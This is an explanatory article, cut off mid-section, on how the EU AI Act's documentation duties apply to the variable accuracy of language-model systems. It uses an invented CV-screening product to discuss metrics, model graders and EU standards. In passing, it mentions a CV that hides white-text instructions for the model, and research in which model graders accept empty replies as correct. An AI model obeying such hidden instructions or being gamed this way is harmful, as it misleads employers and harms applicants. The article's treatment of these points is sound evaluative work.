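# Describing the variable behaviour of language models in documentation for high-risk AI systems

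## What a provider must tell the people who oversee a high-risk system

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Apart from outright bans, its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. A company that sells a high-risk system will have to state how accurate the system is in a document given to every customer. It will also have to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand what it can and cannot do.

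A program that follows fixed rules gives the same answer to the same input every time, so anyone who repeats its test will get the same score. Many companies now build their products on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and one number cannot describe how a language model behaves. It can answer the same question differently on two occasions, or change its answer when someone rewords the request. It may do worse on inputs unlike those in the test, and its supplier may replace it with a newer version. The Act requires the provider to tell customers what they can expect after the test, so a percentage from one test is not enough.

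### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, while a rare word may split into several. The text that goes into the model is called the prompt, and in a commercial product it usually combines the seller's instructions with whatever the user typed or uploaded. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, and temperature is a setting that changes how random the pick is. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%. At temperature 1, the answer will be "yes" about seven times in ten. At temperature 0.5, the software in effect squares both probabilities (giving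 0.49 and 0.09) and rescales them to add up to one, which raises "yes" to about 84%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which removes the random draw but not every cause of variation.

### The parties, and an example

In an invented example, a company sells employers a CV-screening system. The system reads a job application and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the applicant meets the job's minimum requirements, such as a nursing licence or three years of bookkeeping. The company built the system on another company's language model and tested the system on 500 past applications before launch. The employers' recruiters oversee the system in daily use and can overrule its answers.

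The seller of the screening system is its provider. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and for professional purposes. An employer that builds its own screening tool also has the provider's duties, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

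The Act describes people in the recruiter's role as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", or "overseers" for short. The seller of the screening system is a "downstream provider" in relation to the company that supplies the upstream language model. The downstream provider must declare the system's accuracy, even though the other company made the model that produces the answers. What information that company owes the downstream provider is a separate matter.

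### What makes a system high-risk

*European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) describes two routes by which a system can become high-risk. Article 6(1), read with Annex I, covers AI in the context of product safety. Article 6(2), read with Annex III, covers stand-alone systems in eight areas of use. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) lists these areas as including employment, biometrics, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The screening system almost certainly takes the Annex III route, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as its example of a high-risk tool in employment.

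Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which under Article 3 the provider defines in its instructions for use, technical documentation, sales material and promotional statements. A recruitment product can therefore fall under the high-risk rules even if the general-purpose language model it is built on does not. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), under the draft the rules cover even general-purpose systems if their documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

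Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot establish that its system is harmless merely by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision, because human oversight does not change what the system is for. A better argument would be that checking minimum requirements is clerical work, since Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, provided that they do not profile people. Hogan Lovells report a recruitment example from the draft in which a tool that only verifies professional accreditations against official registers may qualify. The invented system does much more than that, because it reads free text and judges whether, say, two years in a family shop count as bookkeeping experience. To claim the exemption, the provider would have to document its reasoning before putting the product on the market, and that reasoning would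 be hard to write for a product so close to the Commission's own example of a high-risk system.

### Accuracy "which can be expected": Article 13

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use, the document that matters most to overseers. Under its second paragraph, the information in them must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and comprehensible to deployers. Being both concise and complete is difficult when a system's behaviour varies.

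Point (b)(ii) of the third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 13* text requires the instructions to give the levels of accuracy ("including its metrics"), robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested and validated the system "and which can be expected". The instructions must also describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on those expected levels. This text incorporates the amendments in force since 27 July 2026.

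That wording covers both the level the system reached in testing and the level "which can be expected" in use. The provider of the screening system measured the first by running it on 500 applications and counting the right answers. The second concerns future applications, which may be for jobs the test never included, and the model may draw different tokens when it processes them. To get from the tested level to the expected level, the provider must argue, for example, that the 500 applications resemble the ones to come and that a second run of the test would have given much the same score. Article 13 does not explain how to make that argument or how strong it has to be.

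Under the clause on circumstances, a provider must name the conditions that it knows or could foresee may change the system's accuracy. It does not have to promise that accuracy will hold everywhere. Several such conditions are foreseeable by now for a language model. One is the phrasing of a job's requirements, if employers can write them in their own words. Another is an application in a language or from an occupation missing from the 500.

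Other points in Article 13(3) also bear on variable behaviour. "When appropriate", the instructions must cover the system's performance for the specific groups of people on whom deployers will use it, and must specify the input data it needs. They must also describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had already planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. They must state what maintenance the system needs, including software updates, and, where relevant, explain how deployers can collect and interpret its logs. An employer that keeps these logs can check whether the same application received two different answers.

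### What overseers must be able to understand: Article 14

Paragraph 4(a) of the European Commission's *Article 14* text requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, to monitor its operation, and to detect anomalies and "unexpected performance". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

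A recruiter can recognise unexpected performance only if she knows what to expect. Suppose she submits an application on Monday and gets a yes, then submits it again by mistake on Tuesday and gets a no. This could be a malfunction she should report, or ordinary behaviour that affects a known share of borderline applications. She cannot tell which unless she knows how often the system gives different answers to the same application. An average accuracy figure does not help, because two systems with the same average can differ greatly in how often this happens.

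The rest of paragraph 4 depends on the same knowledge. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or reverse it, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build measures for this into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The screening company could have the software run each application twice and flag any disagreement, or it could tell employers to have a recruiter read every application that received a no. The Act does not require either measure. Its only fixed rule on double checking, in paragraph 5, requires two people to verify a match from certain biometric identification systems. There is no equivalent rule for recruitment.

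Unlike Article 13, Article 14(4) does not specify a document, so an interface that showed recruiters which answers were unstable could meet part of its requirements. The provider must still describe the oversight measures in writing, because Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to include them.

### The declared figure: Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Paragraph 3 adds that the "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" of a system "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use".

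Paragraph 3 uses plurals, and nothing in it limits the provider to declaring accuracy as a single percentage. The screening company could declare how often the system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant and, separately, how often it passes an unqualified one. It could also give a range. Declaring only one figure is a habit carried over from simpler products.

### The fuller file: Article 11 and Annex IV

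The technical documentation is a much larger file than the instructions. Article 11 requires the provider to draw it up before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* text lists its readers as national competent authorities, which supervise the rules in each country, and notified bodies, independent organisations that assess certain products before sale. The list does not include deployers, so the recruiter may never see a fact about the system's variability if it appears only in the technical documentation.

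The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain and requires much more about testing than Article 13 does. The provider must describe its validation and testing procedures and the data it used. It must keep the test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It must also explain why its performance metrics suit this particular system, which Article 13 does not require. Where relevant, it must disclose its use of pre-trained systems from third parties and how it integrated or modified them. For the screening company, this means describing the upstream model. The file also contains the instructions for use, so an authority can compare what the provider told its customers with what it measured.

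The facts about the CV-screening system are divided between the two documents. Annex IV requires each item only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

| Fact about the CV-screening system | Instructions for use | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Its purpose: judging whether applicants meet minimum requirements | Required, Art. 13(3)(b)(i) | Required, point 1(a) |
| Level of accuracy and the metric | Required, Arts. 13(3)(b)(ii) and 15(3) | Required, with reasons for the choice of metric, points 2(g), 3 and 4 |
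| Circumstances that may change the accuracy | Required if known and foreseeable, Art. 13(3)(b)(ii) | Required as part of the system's limitations, point 3 |
| Accuracy for particular groups of applicants | "When appropriate", Art. 13(3)(b)(v) | Required, point 3 |
| Main characteristics of the 500 test applications | "When appropriate", Art. 13(3)(b)(vi) | Required, point 2(g) |
| Test logs and signed test reports | No express requirement | Required, point 2(g) |
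| Use of another company's model | No express requirement | Required where relevant, point 2(a) |
| Measures that help recruiters oversee the system | Required, Art. 13(3)(d) | Required, with an assessment of what is needed, points 2(e) and 3 |
| Relevant changes the provider makes over the system's life | Only changes planned in advance, Art. 13(3)(c) | Required, point 6 |

The row on the upstream model is unusual because no point specifically requires the provider to disclose that model. An employer could read all the instructions for the screening system and not learn that its answers come from another company's language model. However, the clause on circumstances arguably requires the provider to mention this whenever a change of model could affect accuracy.

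### No misleading statements: Recital 74

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but create no duties by themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 74* urges providers, but does not require them, to communicate the declared performance figures in an easily understandable way, "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements".

The recital still helps in reading Article 13, which, unlike the recital, is binding and requires information to be correct and clear. A percentage can accurately report a test result and still mislead someone who reads it as a promise. Suppose the screening company printed its score on the 500 applications without giving the metric or the test conditions, or saying that a second run might differ. The score could be accurate, but a recruiter would still come away with a false idea of what the system will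 do with the next application.

### When the duties apply

These duties do not bind the screening company yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include CV screening, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I. According to its recitals, the date was moved because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

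The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15. Article 11 already allowed small and medium-sized companies to supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce, and the Omnibus extended that option to the somewhat larger "small mid-caps". It also allows some requirements, including those in Articles 13 to 15, to be limited for AI in regulated products where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

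Under the amended Article 111, a system that its provider launched before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The launch date is the day the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so the screening company could keep signing up new employers after December 2027 with an unchanged product and no new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. Neither Article 111 nor the recital that explains it mentions a new upstream model, although that is probably the design change such a company will face most often.

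### The missing guidelines

The Act obliges the Commission to publish guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and the Omnibus restated their scope as Articles 8 to 15, plus Articles 25 and 26 on the duties of suppliers and deployers. These guidelines are separate from the 167-page draft of May 2026, which deals only with whether a system is high-risk. Hogan Lovells noted at the time that guidelines on the obligations would follow. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission text, listed them among the documents the Commission would develop during 2026. No draft or final version had been found by early December 2026.

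The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a consultation that opened on 16 November and runs until 15 January 2027. The template is for certain deployers, who must assess how their use of a system affects people's rights. Providers must still work out what to declare. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished harmonised standard, on quality management, with the others still in development. Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA, has written a guide to human oversight under Article 14.

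A provider preparing its accuracy declaration for December 2027 has little to work from beyond the Act's articles. Article 3, as amended, defines 70 terms, including "performance" but not "accuracy".

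## What "accuracy", "robustness" and "consistent performance" mean

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the performance of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The closest thing to an official definition of accuracy is almost the same. In its June 2025 request for technical standards from Europe's standards bodies, the Commission describes accuracy as the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" (quoted in Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right.

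The screening company's system gave the correct answer for 450 of the 500 past applications, so its statistical accuracy was 90%. Every error lowers that figure by the same amount, although a wrong "no" can deprive a qualified nurse of an interview and a wrong "yes" takes up a few minutes of a recruiter's time. Under the Commission's request, any assessment of accuracy must take account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a count of correct answers does not do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore treat accuracy in the Act as an umbrella term for how well a system works.

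A language model can also fail at its task without giving a wrong answer. It may reply that it needs more information, or produce text that the surrounding software cannot read as a yes or a no. The invented system answered all 500 applications, but if a system left some unanswered, excluding them from the count would raise its reported percentage even though it had done less of the work. These cases are also failures of accuracy in the broader sense, and the provider should count them.

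### Robustness: stable under what, and in what respect

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes this robustness requirement, which concerns unintentional problems, from cybersecurity, which concerns attacks. A badly scanned CV tests the robustness of a CV-screening system. An applicant who hides an instruction to the model in white text on a white page tests its cybersecurity, even if both CVs produce the same wrong answer.

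They also point to a mismatch within the article. Paragraph 1 asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, which leaves room to weigh costs, whereas "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 sounds like a demand for the maximum. If running each application five times and taking the majority answer would remove a few errors, a provider could argue under paragraph 1 that the gain does not justify five times the computing bill. That argument is much harder to make under a literal reading of paragraph 4, especially as the paragraph names technical redundancy as one way to achieve robustness.

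According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what"), which disturbances the system must withstand ("robustness to what"), and where the system operates. Robustness is therefore not a fixed property of the system, and the statement "The screening system is robust" is incomplete. A complete statement would be "The system's statistical accuracy falls by less than two points when CVs arrive as scans instead of text files", which a tester could show to be false.

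### Three readings of "perform consistently"

Nolte and colleagues observe that the Act does not define "consistently" in Article 15(1). The word has at least three possible meanings for a language model.

The most demanding reading is that the same input should always produce the same output. Statistical accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose the screening company repeats its test and the system again gets 450 of the 500 right. If the 50 errors fall on the same applications both times, no applicant's answer has changed. If they fall on 50 different applications, 100 applicants have received one yes and one no. Two scores of 90% are therefore compatible with a disagreement rate anywhere from 0% to 20%.

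The wording of Article 15(1) gives this reading little support. The system must perform consistently "in those respects", meaning in its levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a level is a property of many answers together. Run-to-run variation fits better under robustness. A random draw that flips an answer is an unintentional cause, and one could fairly call the result an inconsistency "within the system". Under the approach in *Lost in Vagueness*, a provider could specify that each individual answer must stay stable, but Article 15 does not clearly oblige it to.

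Consistency could instead mean that average quality holds steady over time. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could refer to low variance of a performance metric over time, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the Article 15 requirements as ones that providers must maintain through the lifecycle. This reading best fits the phrase "throughout their lifecycle", but the provider still has to choose how often to measure and how much change to accept. If a system scores 90% in January and 88% in June, it may have got worse, or the June applications may have been slightly harder.

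The remaining reading is that quality should be the same for different groups of people. The screening system could be right for 90% of applicants overall but only 70% of those who trained abroad, if they made up a tenth of the test and the system got about 92% of the others right. This reading stretches the word "consistently", since the sentence is about time and does not mention groups. Annex IV provides a firmer basis for the duty to look at groups, and Nolte and colleagues accordingly treat accuracy as something to measure both overall and by group.

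A provider that wants to satisfy all three readings has to measure three different things, and a good result on one is only weak evidence of good results on the others.

### The four choices behind an accuracy figure

The word "appropriate" in Article 15(1) is as open to interpretation as "consistently". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the judgement of what is appropriate into four choices that a provider makes: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, which data to measure them on, and what threshold counts as good enough. They call these choices techno-normative because each has a technical form and also determines whose errors matter.

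Their running example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from pictures of moles. They begin with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as high. (The news headline they cite has the app 99.8% accurate "in ruling out cancer", which may mean that 99.8% of its all-clears were right. That is a different metric again, and most readers would not notice.)

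An invented example shows how much the choices can change the result. Suppose 20 people in a population of 10,000 have melanoma. A real detector finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 500 of the healthy people, about 5%. A sham program answers no every time. Now suppose a specialist clinic tests both programs on 1,000 patients, half of whom have melanoma, and the detector's error rates stay the same.

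| | Sham program | Real detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Population: 20 melanomas in 10,000 people** | | |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall: share of melanomas found | 0% | 90% |
| Precision: share of alarms that are right | no alarms | 3.5% |
| **Clinic: 500 melanomas in 1,000 patients** | | |
| Accuracy | 50% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | no alarms | 94.7% |

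**Choosing a metric.** In the general population, the sham program scores higher than the detector on statistical accuracy but lower on recall. The detector does very well if the aim is to miss no cancers, but very badly if the aim is to spare healthy people a needless appointment, since 500 of its 518 alarms are false. The provider must explain its choice of metric, but according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, neither the Act nor any existing technical standard prescribes a metric for a given use or the form the explanation should take.

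The CV-screening test has the opposite imbalance, because most of the applicants were qualified. Of the 500, 400 met the minimum requirements and 100 did not, so a program that always answered yes would score 80%. The system said yes to 380 of the 400 qualified applicants, a recall of 95%. It said no to only 70 of the 100 unqualified ones, and this share (70%) is its specificity. The remaining 20 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants are the 50 errors, and the accuracy figure of 90% doesn't show how they are split between the two groups. It also doesn't show how often a no is wrong, which a recruiter looking at a rejected application might want to know. The system said no 90 times, and in 20 of those cases (22%) the applicant was qualified.

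**Balancing metrics.** A provider that cares about both kinds of error can attach a weight to each. Suppose a rival screening system wrongly rejects 40 qualified applicants and wrongly passes 5 unqualified ones. It makes 45 errors to the invented system's 50, so its statistical accuracy is higher, at 91% to 90%. But if a wrong rejection counts three times as much as a wrong pass, the invented system does better, with 90 penalty points (3 × 20 + 30) to the rival's 125 (3 × 40 + 5). The company needs some basis for choosing a weight of three. For melanoma, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using such a multiplier at all assumes one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute.

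Ready-made combinations hide the weighting. The F-score merges precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A higher β gives recall more weight. In the general population, the detector scores about 7% with β at 1 and about 15% with β at 2. Hardly anyone could infer a view about missed cancers from either score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress that the effect of β is not linear, so even a developer who knows how much more recall should matter will struggle to pick the right value. They favour reporting the metrics separately so that authorities and deployers can see the trade-off. The provider still has to make that trade-off when it sets a threshold for each metric.

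**Choosing the test data.** The same detector has a precision of 3.5% in the population and 94.7% in the clinic, and a seller could truthfully report either figure. Test data therefore has to resemble the people on whom deployers will use the system. Developers usually sample so that the test set has the right proportions of, say, men and women or older and younger patients. As the list of characteristics grows, they need either a huge dataset or a compromise, which often gets the proportions right for each characteristic but wrong for combinations of them. For example, a test set can contain enough women and enough Black patients but very few Black women.

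Other details, such as which camera took the picture, can matter just as much. If the data include several pictures of the same patient, the developer should probably keep them all in either the training data or the test data, or the score will be a worse measure of how the software handles new patients. The developer must also estimate how much the score would change with a different sample.

Whether 90% recall is enough depends on what the software replaces. If a hospital used it instead of yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would expect it to do better than dermatologists. A weaker system might be acceptable as an addition to ordinary visits to a family doctor. A provider that uses human performance as the threshold must still decide whether to compare the software with the average human or the best, and whether it has to do better on every metric or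 only on some. It must also decide whether each subgroup has to meet the threshold, and how much of the measured range of uncertainty should lie above it. If the task is wholly new, there is no human record to compare with, and the provider has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

The screening company could compare its system with recruiters who read the same 500 applications. If the recruiters wrongly rejected 8% of qualified applicants, the system's 5% would look good. These rates leave out the 30 unqualified applicants the system passed, which an employer hiring nurses might care about more.

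### When no single answer is right

Melanoma detection is a convenient example because experts have labelled the test pictures, so checking an answer only requires comparing it with the label. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge this and expect similar choices to arise elsewhere, often in more complex forms. Free text is one such case. Suppose the screening company adds a feature that explains each yes or no in two sentences. Thousands of different explanations of one decision could be acceptable, so there is no answer key and someone must judge each text.

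Developers usually begin with a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader can check one by one. For the screening system, the rubric might require that the explanation identify the requirement that decided the outcome, state nothing that is absent from the application, and not mention age or family. A rubric makes grading more uniform, but it also fixes the definition of quality in advance. An explanation could meet all these criteria and still be too vague to help a recruiter.

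Human raters then apply the rubric, ideally at least two per text so that the company can see how often they agree. Raw agreement overstates their reliability when most texts are good. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of the explanations and agree on 90% of them. Raters who passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the raters agree only that well, a score based on their verdicts is unreliable however many texts they read. The cause is often an ambiguous criterion, which the company can rewrite.

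Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model apply the rubric. They can then grade every output after every update, but using a model as the grader adds a second source of error to the declared figure.

#### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the company knows how often the grader errs, it can correct for this. It needs two rates. The grader's sensitivity is the share of acceptable texts that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable texts that it fails. The share of texts the grader passes is then a mixture of correct passes and mistaken ones:

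observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader passes 90% of the explanations, and that its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 80%. The true share of acceptable explanations is then (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.75, or about 93.3%. In a batch of 1,500 explanations, that means 1,400 are acceptable. The grader passes 1,330 of these and 20 of the 100 unacceptable ones, for a total of 1,350, which is 90% of the batch.

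Here the correction raises the score, because the grader wrongly fails 70 good explanations and wrongly passes only 20 bad ones. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The corrected result is reliable only if the two rates in the formula are accurate. If the grader's sensitivity were 92% instead of 95%, the corrected result would be 97.2%. At 97% it would be 90.9%. A three-point error in the sensitivity can therefore change the declared figure by more than the correction did. At a sensitivity of 88% the formula gives 103%, which is impossible, so the company would know that at least one of its inputs is wrong. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 100%, the grader passes good and bad texts equally often, the denominator is zero, and no correction is possible.

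To estimate the two rates, people have to grade a sample of the same texts by hand, and the main difficulty is getting enough unacceptable ones. If 93% of explanations are acceptable, a hand-graded sample of 200 contains about 14 unacceptable ones, and the company would have to estimate specificity from those 14. It could search for more bad examples or write some, but the grader may detect artificial mistakes more easily than real ones. The rates may also differ between groups of applicants, or change when the screening system's writing style changes.

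#### How reliable model graders have been

Published results from 2025 are mixed. In *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, OpenAI had physicians write the rubrics and then compared a model grader's verdicts with those of physicians. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging for detailed rubrics written by experts, though agreement between the physicians was far from perfect.

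Krumdick and colleagues, in *No Free Labels* (2025), found that model graders did much worse on questions they could not answer correctly themselves, and that giving them a human-written reference answer helped a great deal. A screening company that uses one model both to write explanations and to grade them should therefore expect the grader to miss errors that come from the model's own misunderstandings. If the model wrongly treats a certain diploma as a nursing licence, it may well approve an explanation that makes the same mistake.

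In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues reported a cruder failure. They gave model graders replies with no content, such as a lone colon or an opening phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the graders often marked them as correct. Newer models may grade these replies correctly, but the result is still a good reason to include empty and evasive texts in the hand-graded sample, since a grader that does well on ordinary answers can fail on strange ones.

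### Where the European standards stand

A provider would normally look to a harmonised standard for help with this. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Using a standard is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways.

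The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists accuracy and robustness as separate subjects. JTC 21 first planned to cover both in Part 2 of the "AI trustworthiness framework" series, numbered prEN 18229 ("pr" marks a draft). Older descriptions of the series still follow that plan. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who checked the work programme in January 2026, place accuracy in Part 2, and AESIA's *Robustness guideline* lists Part 2 as the coming standard on robustness.

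The committee has since divided the series differently. Part 2 now covers transparency, Part 4 accuracy, and Part 5 robustness. The catalogues of national standards bodies show different stages of this change. In March 2026, the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, listed Part 3 as "Transparency and human oversight". Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists only Parts 1 to 3, with transparency already in Part 2. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entries from DIN, the German standards institute, include the new parts, with a start date of 4 August 2026. One DIN entry for Part 2 combines the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a new summary about transparency, so a provider who orders that draft for its title will get one about transparency instead.

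| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft sent to CEN members for enquiry, May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry ended 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | German project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | German project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

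The two parts that matter most for declared accuracy are therefore the furthest behind. Part 4 is planned to contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for providers in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page. The one finished standard, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its work and sets no level of accuracy for any product.

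Part 4 may well not be ready when the duties begin on 2 December 2027. The original Part 1, which combined logging, transparency and human oversight, closed a comment period in November 2024 according to ISS, and the logging portion went out for enquiry eighteen months later, in May 2026. The same interval from August 2026 would bring Part 4 to enquiry in February 2028. It could go faster, because the drafters can reuse material from the old Part 2, which closed a comment period in January 2026. An exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) also lets a draft that gets a positive result at enquiry skip the formal vote, with remaining comments left for the next version.

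The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission attributed the delays to a shortage of technical expertise and would assess each draft before public enquiry. These assessments may add time. Outsiders also find the work hard to follow, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

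### Will a standard set the number?

Even once Part 4 is finished, the screening company may not learn from it whether 90% is enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict that the standards will set procedures, such as how to select, measure and document metrics, and leave thresholds to providers and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the Act. They argue that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements, that high-risk uses range from exam scoring to cancer detection, and that scientists disagree on acceptable error rates even within one field. They add that international standards on software testing and machine learning already concentrate on procedure and give little guidance on acceptable levels.

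The Commission's request allows specifications based on process, but where applicable it also calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for checking compliance with them. A purely procedural standard could still satisfy the request, because an auditor can objectively verify that a provider reported recall for each group of applicants without knowing what recall is acceptable.

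*Lost in Vagueness* goes further, objecting that the planned standards are horizontal, meaning that they apply to every sector, and do not yet offer the range of technical options that the request calls for. The paper proposes several layers of standards, from general rules to tests, metrics and benchmarks suited to a particular use. A layer for recruitment software could specify which disturbances to test and perhaps which error rates to report. Some narrower documents are already being developed. The Luxembourg data sheet lists ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard under development on evaluating systems that process natural language, which is much closer to the screening company's product than a text for all sectors.

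Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that narrower standards will settle questions of value either, and they are probably right about thresholds. A committee of engineers has no obvious authority to decide how many qualified applicants an employer may wrongly turn away. But layered standards could remove much of the freedom that makes today's figures hard to compare. If every seller of screening software had to report wrong rejections and wrong passes separately, on a prescribed kind of test data, an employer could set its own threshold and see which products met it.

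## Why the same input can give different outputs

If a recruiter submits the same job application twice and gets a yes and then a no, there are two possible causes. A developer may have set the software to pick tokens at random, or the computer may have calculated slightly different token probabilities each time, even though the model and the application hadn't changed. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the first cause.

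The screening company can change the setting that controls random picking if its supplier allows it. The small differences in probability arise inside the servers that run the model, which a company can't control if it rents the model.

### Random picking

A language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Scores can be positive or negative, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is:

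p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the scores by a lower temperature leaves wider gaps between them.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example in which a customer-service program chooses its next step. For simplicity, each step is a single token.

| Next step | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
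|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Out of 1,000 identical requests, the program would deny about one at temperature 0.5, 19 at temperature 1 and 79 at temperature 2. The ranking is the same in every column, with looking up the order first, so the program would do that every time at temperature zero.

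Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k at 2 and the temperature at 1, the program would look up the order 76% of the time, escalate the case 24% of the time and never deny a request. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A top-p of 0.8 would leave the same two steps here.

Even these random draws can be repeated. They come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is always the same for a given starting value, or "seed". For each token, the generator produces a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1 in the example, a number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects escalation, and so on. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, from the same seed, and the copies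 should write identical text.

Reusing the same random draw gives the same token only if the boundaries between tokens are in exactly the same place each time. If a boundary moves from 0.637 to 0.636 on the second run, a draw of 0.6365 selects a different token. On most commercial servers, the boundaries do move slightly.

### From rounding to a different answer

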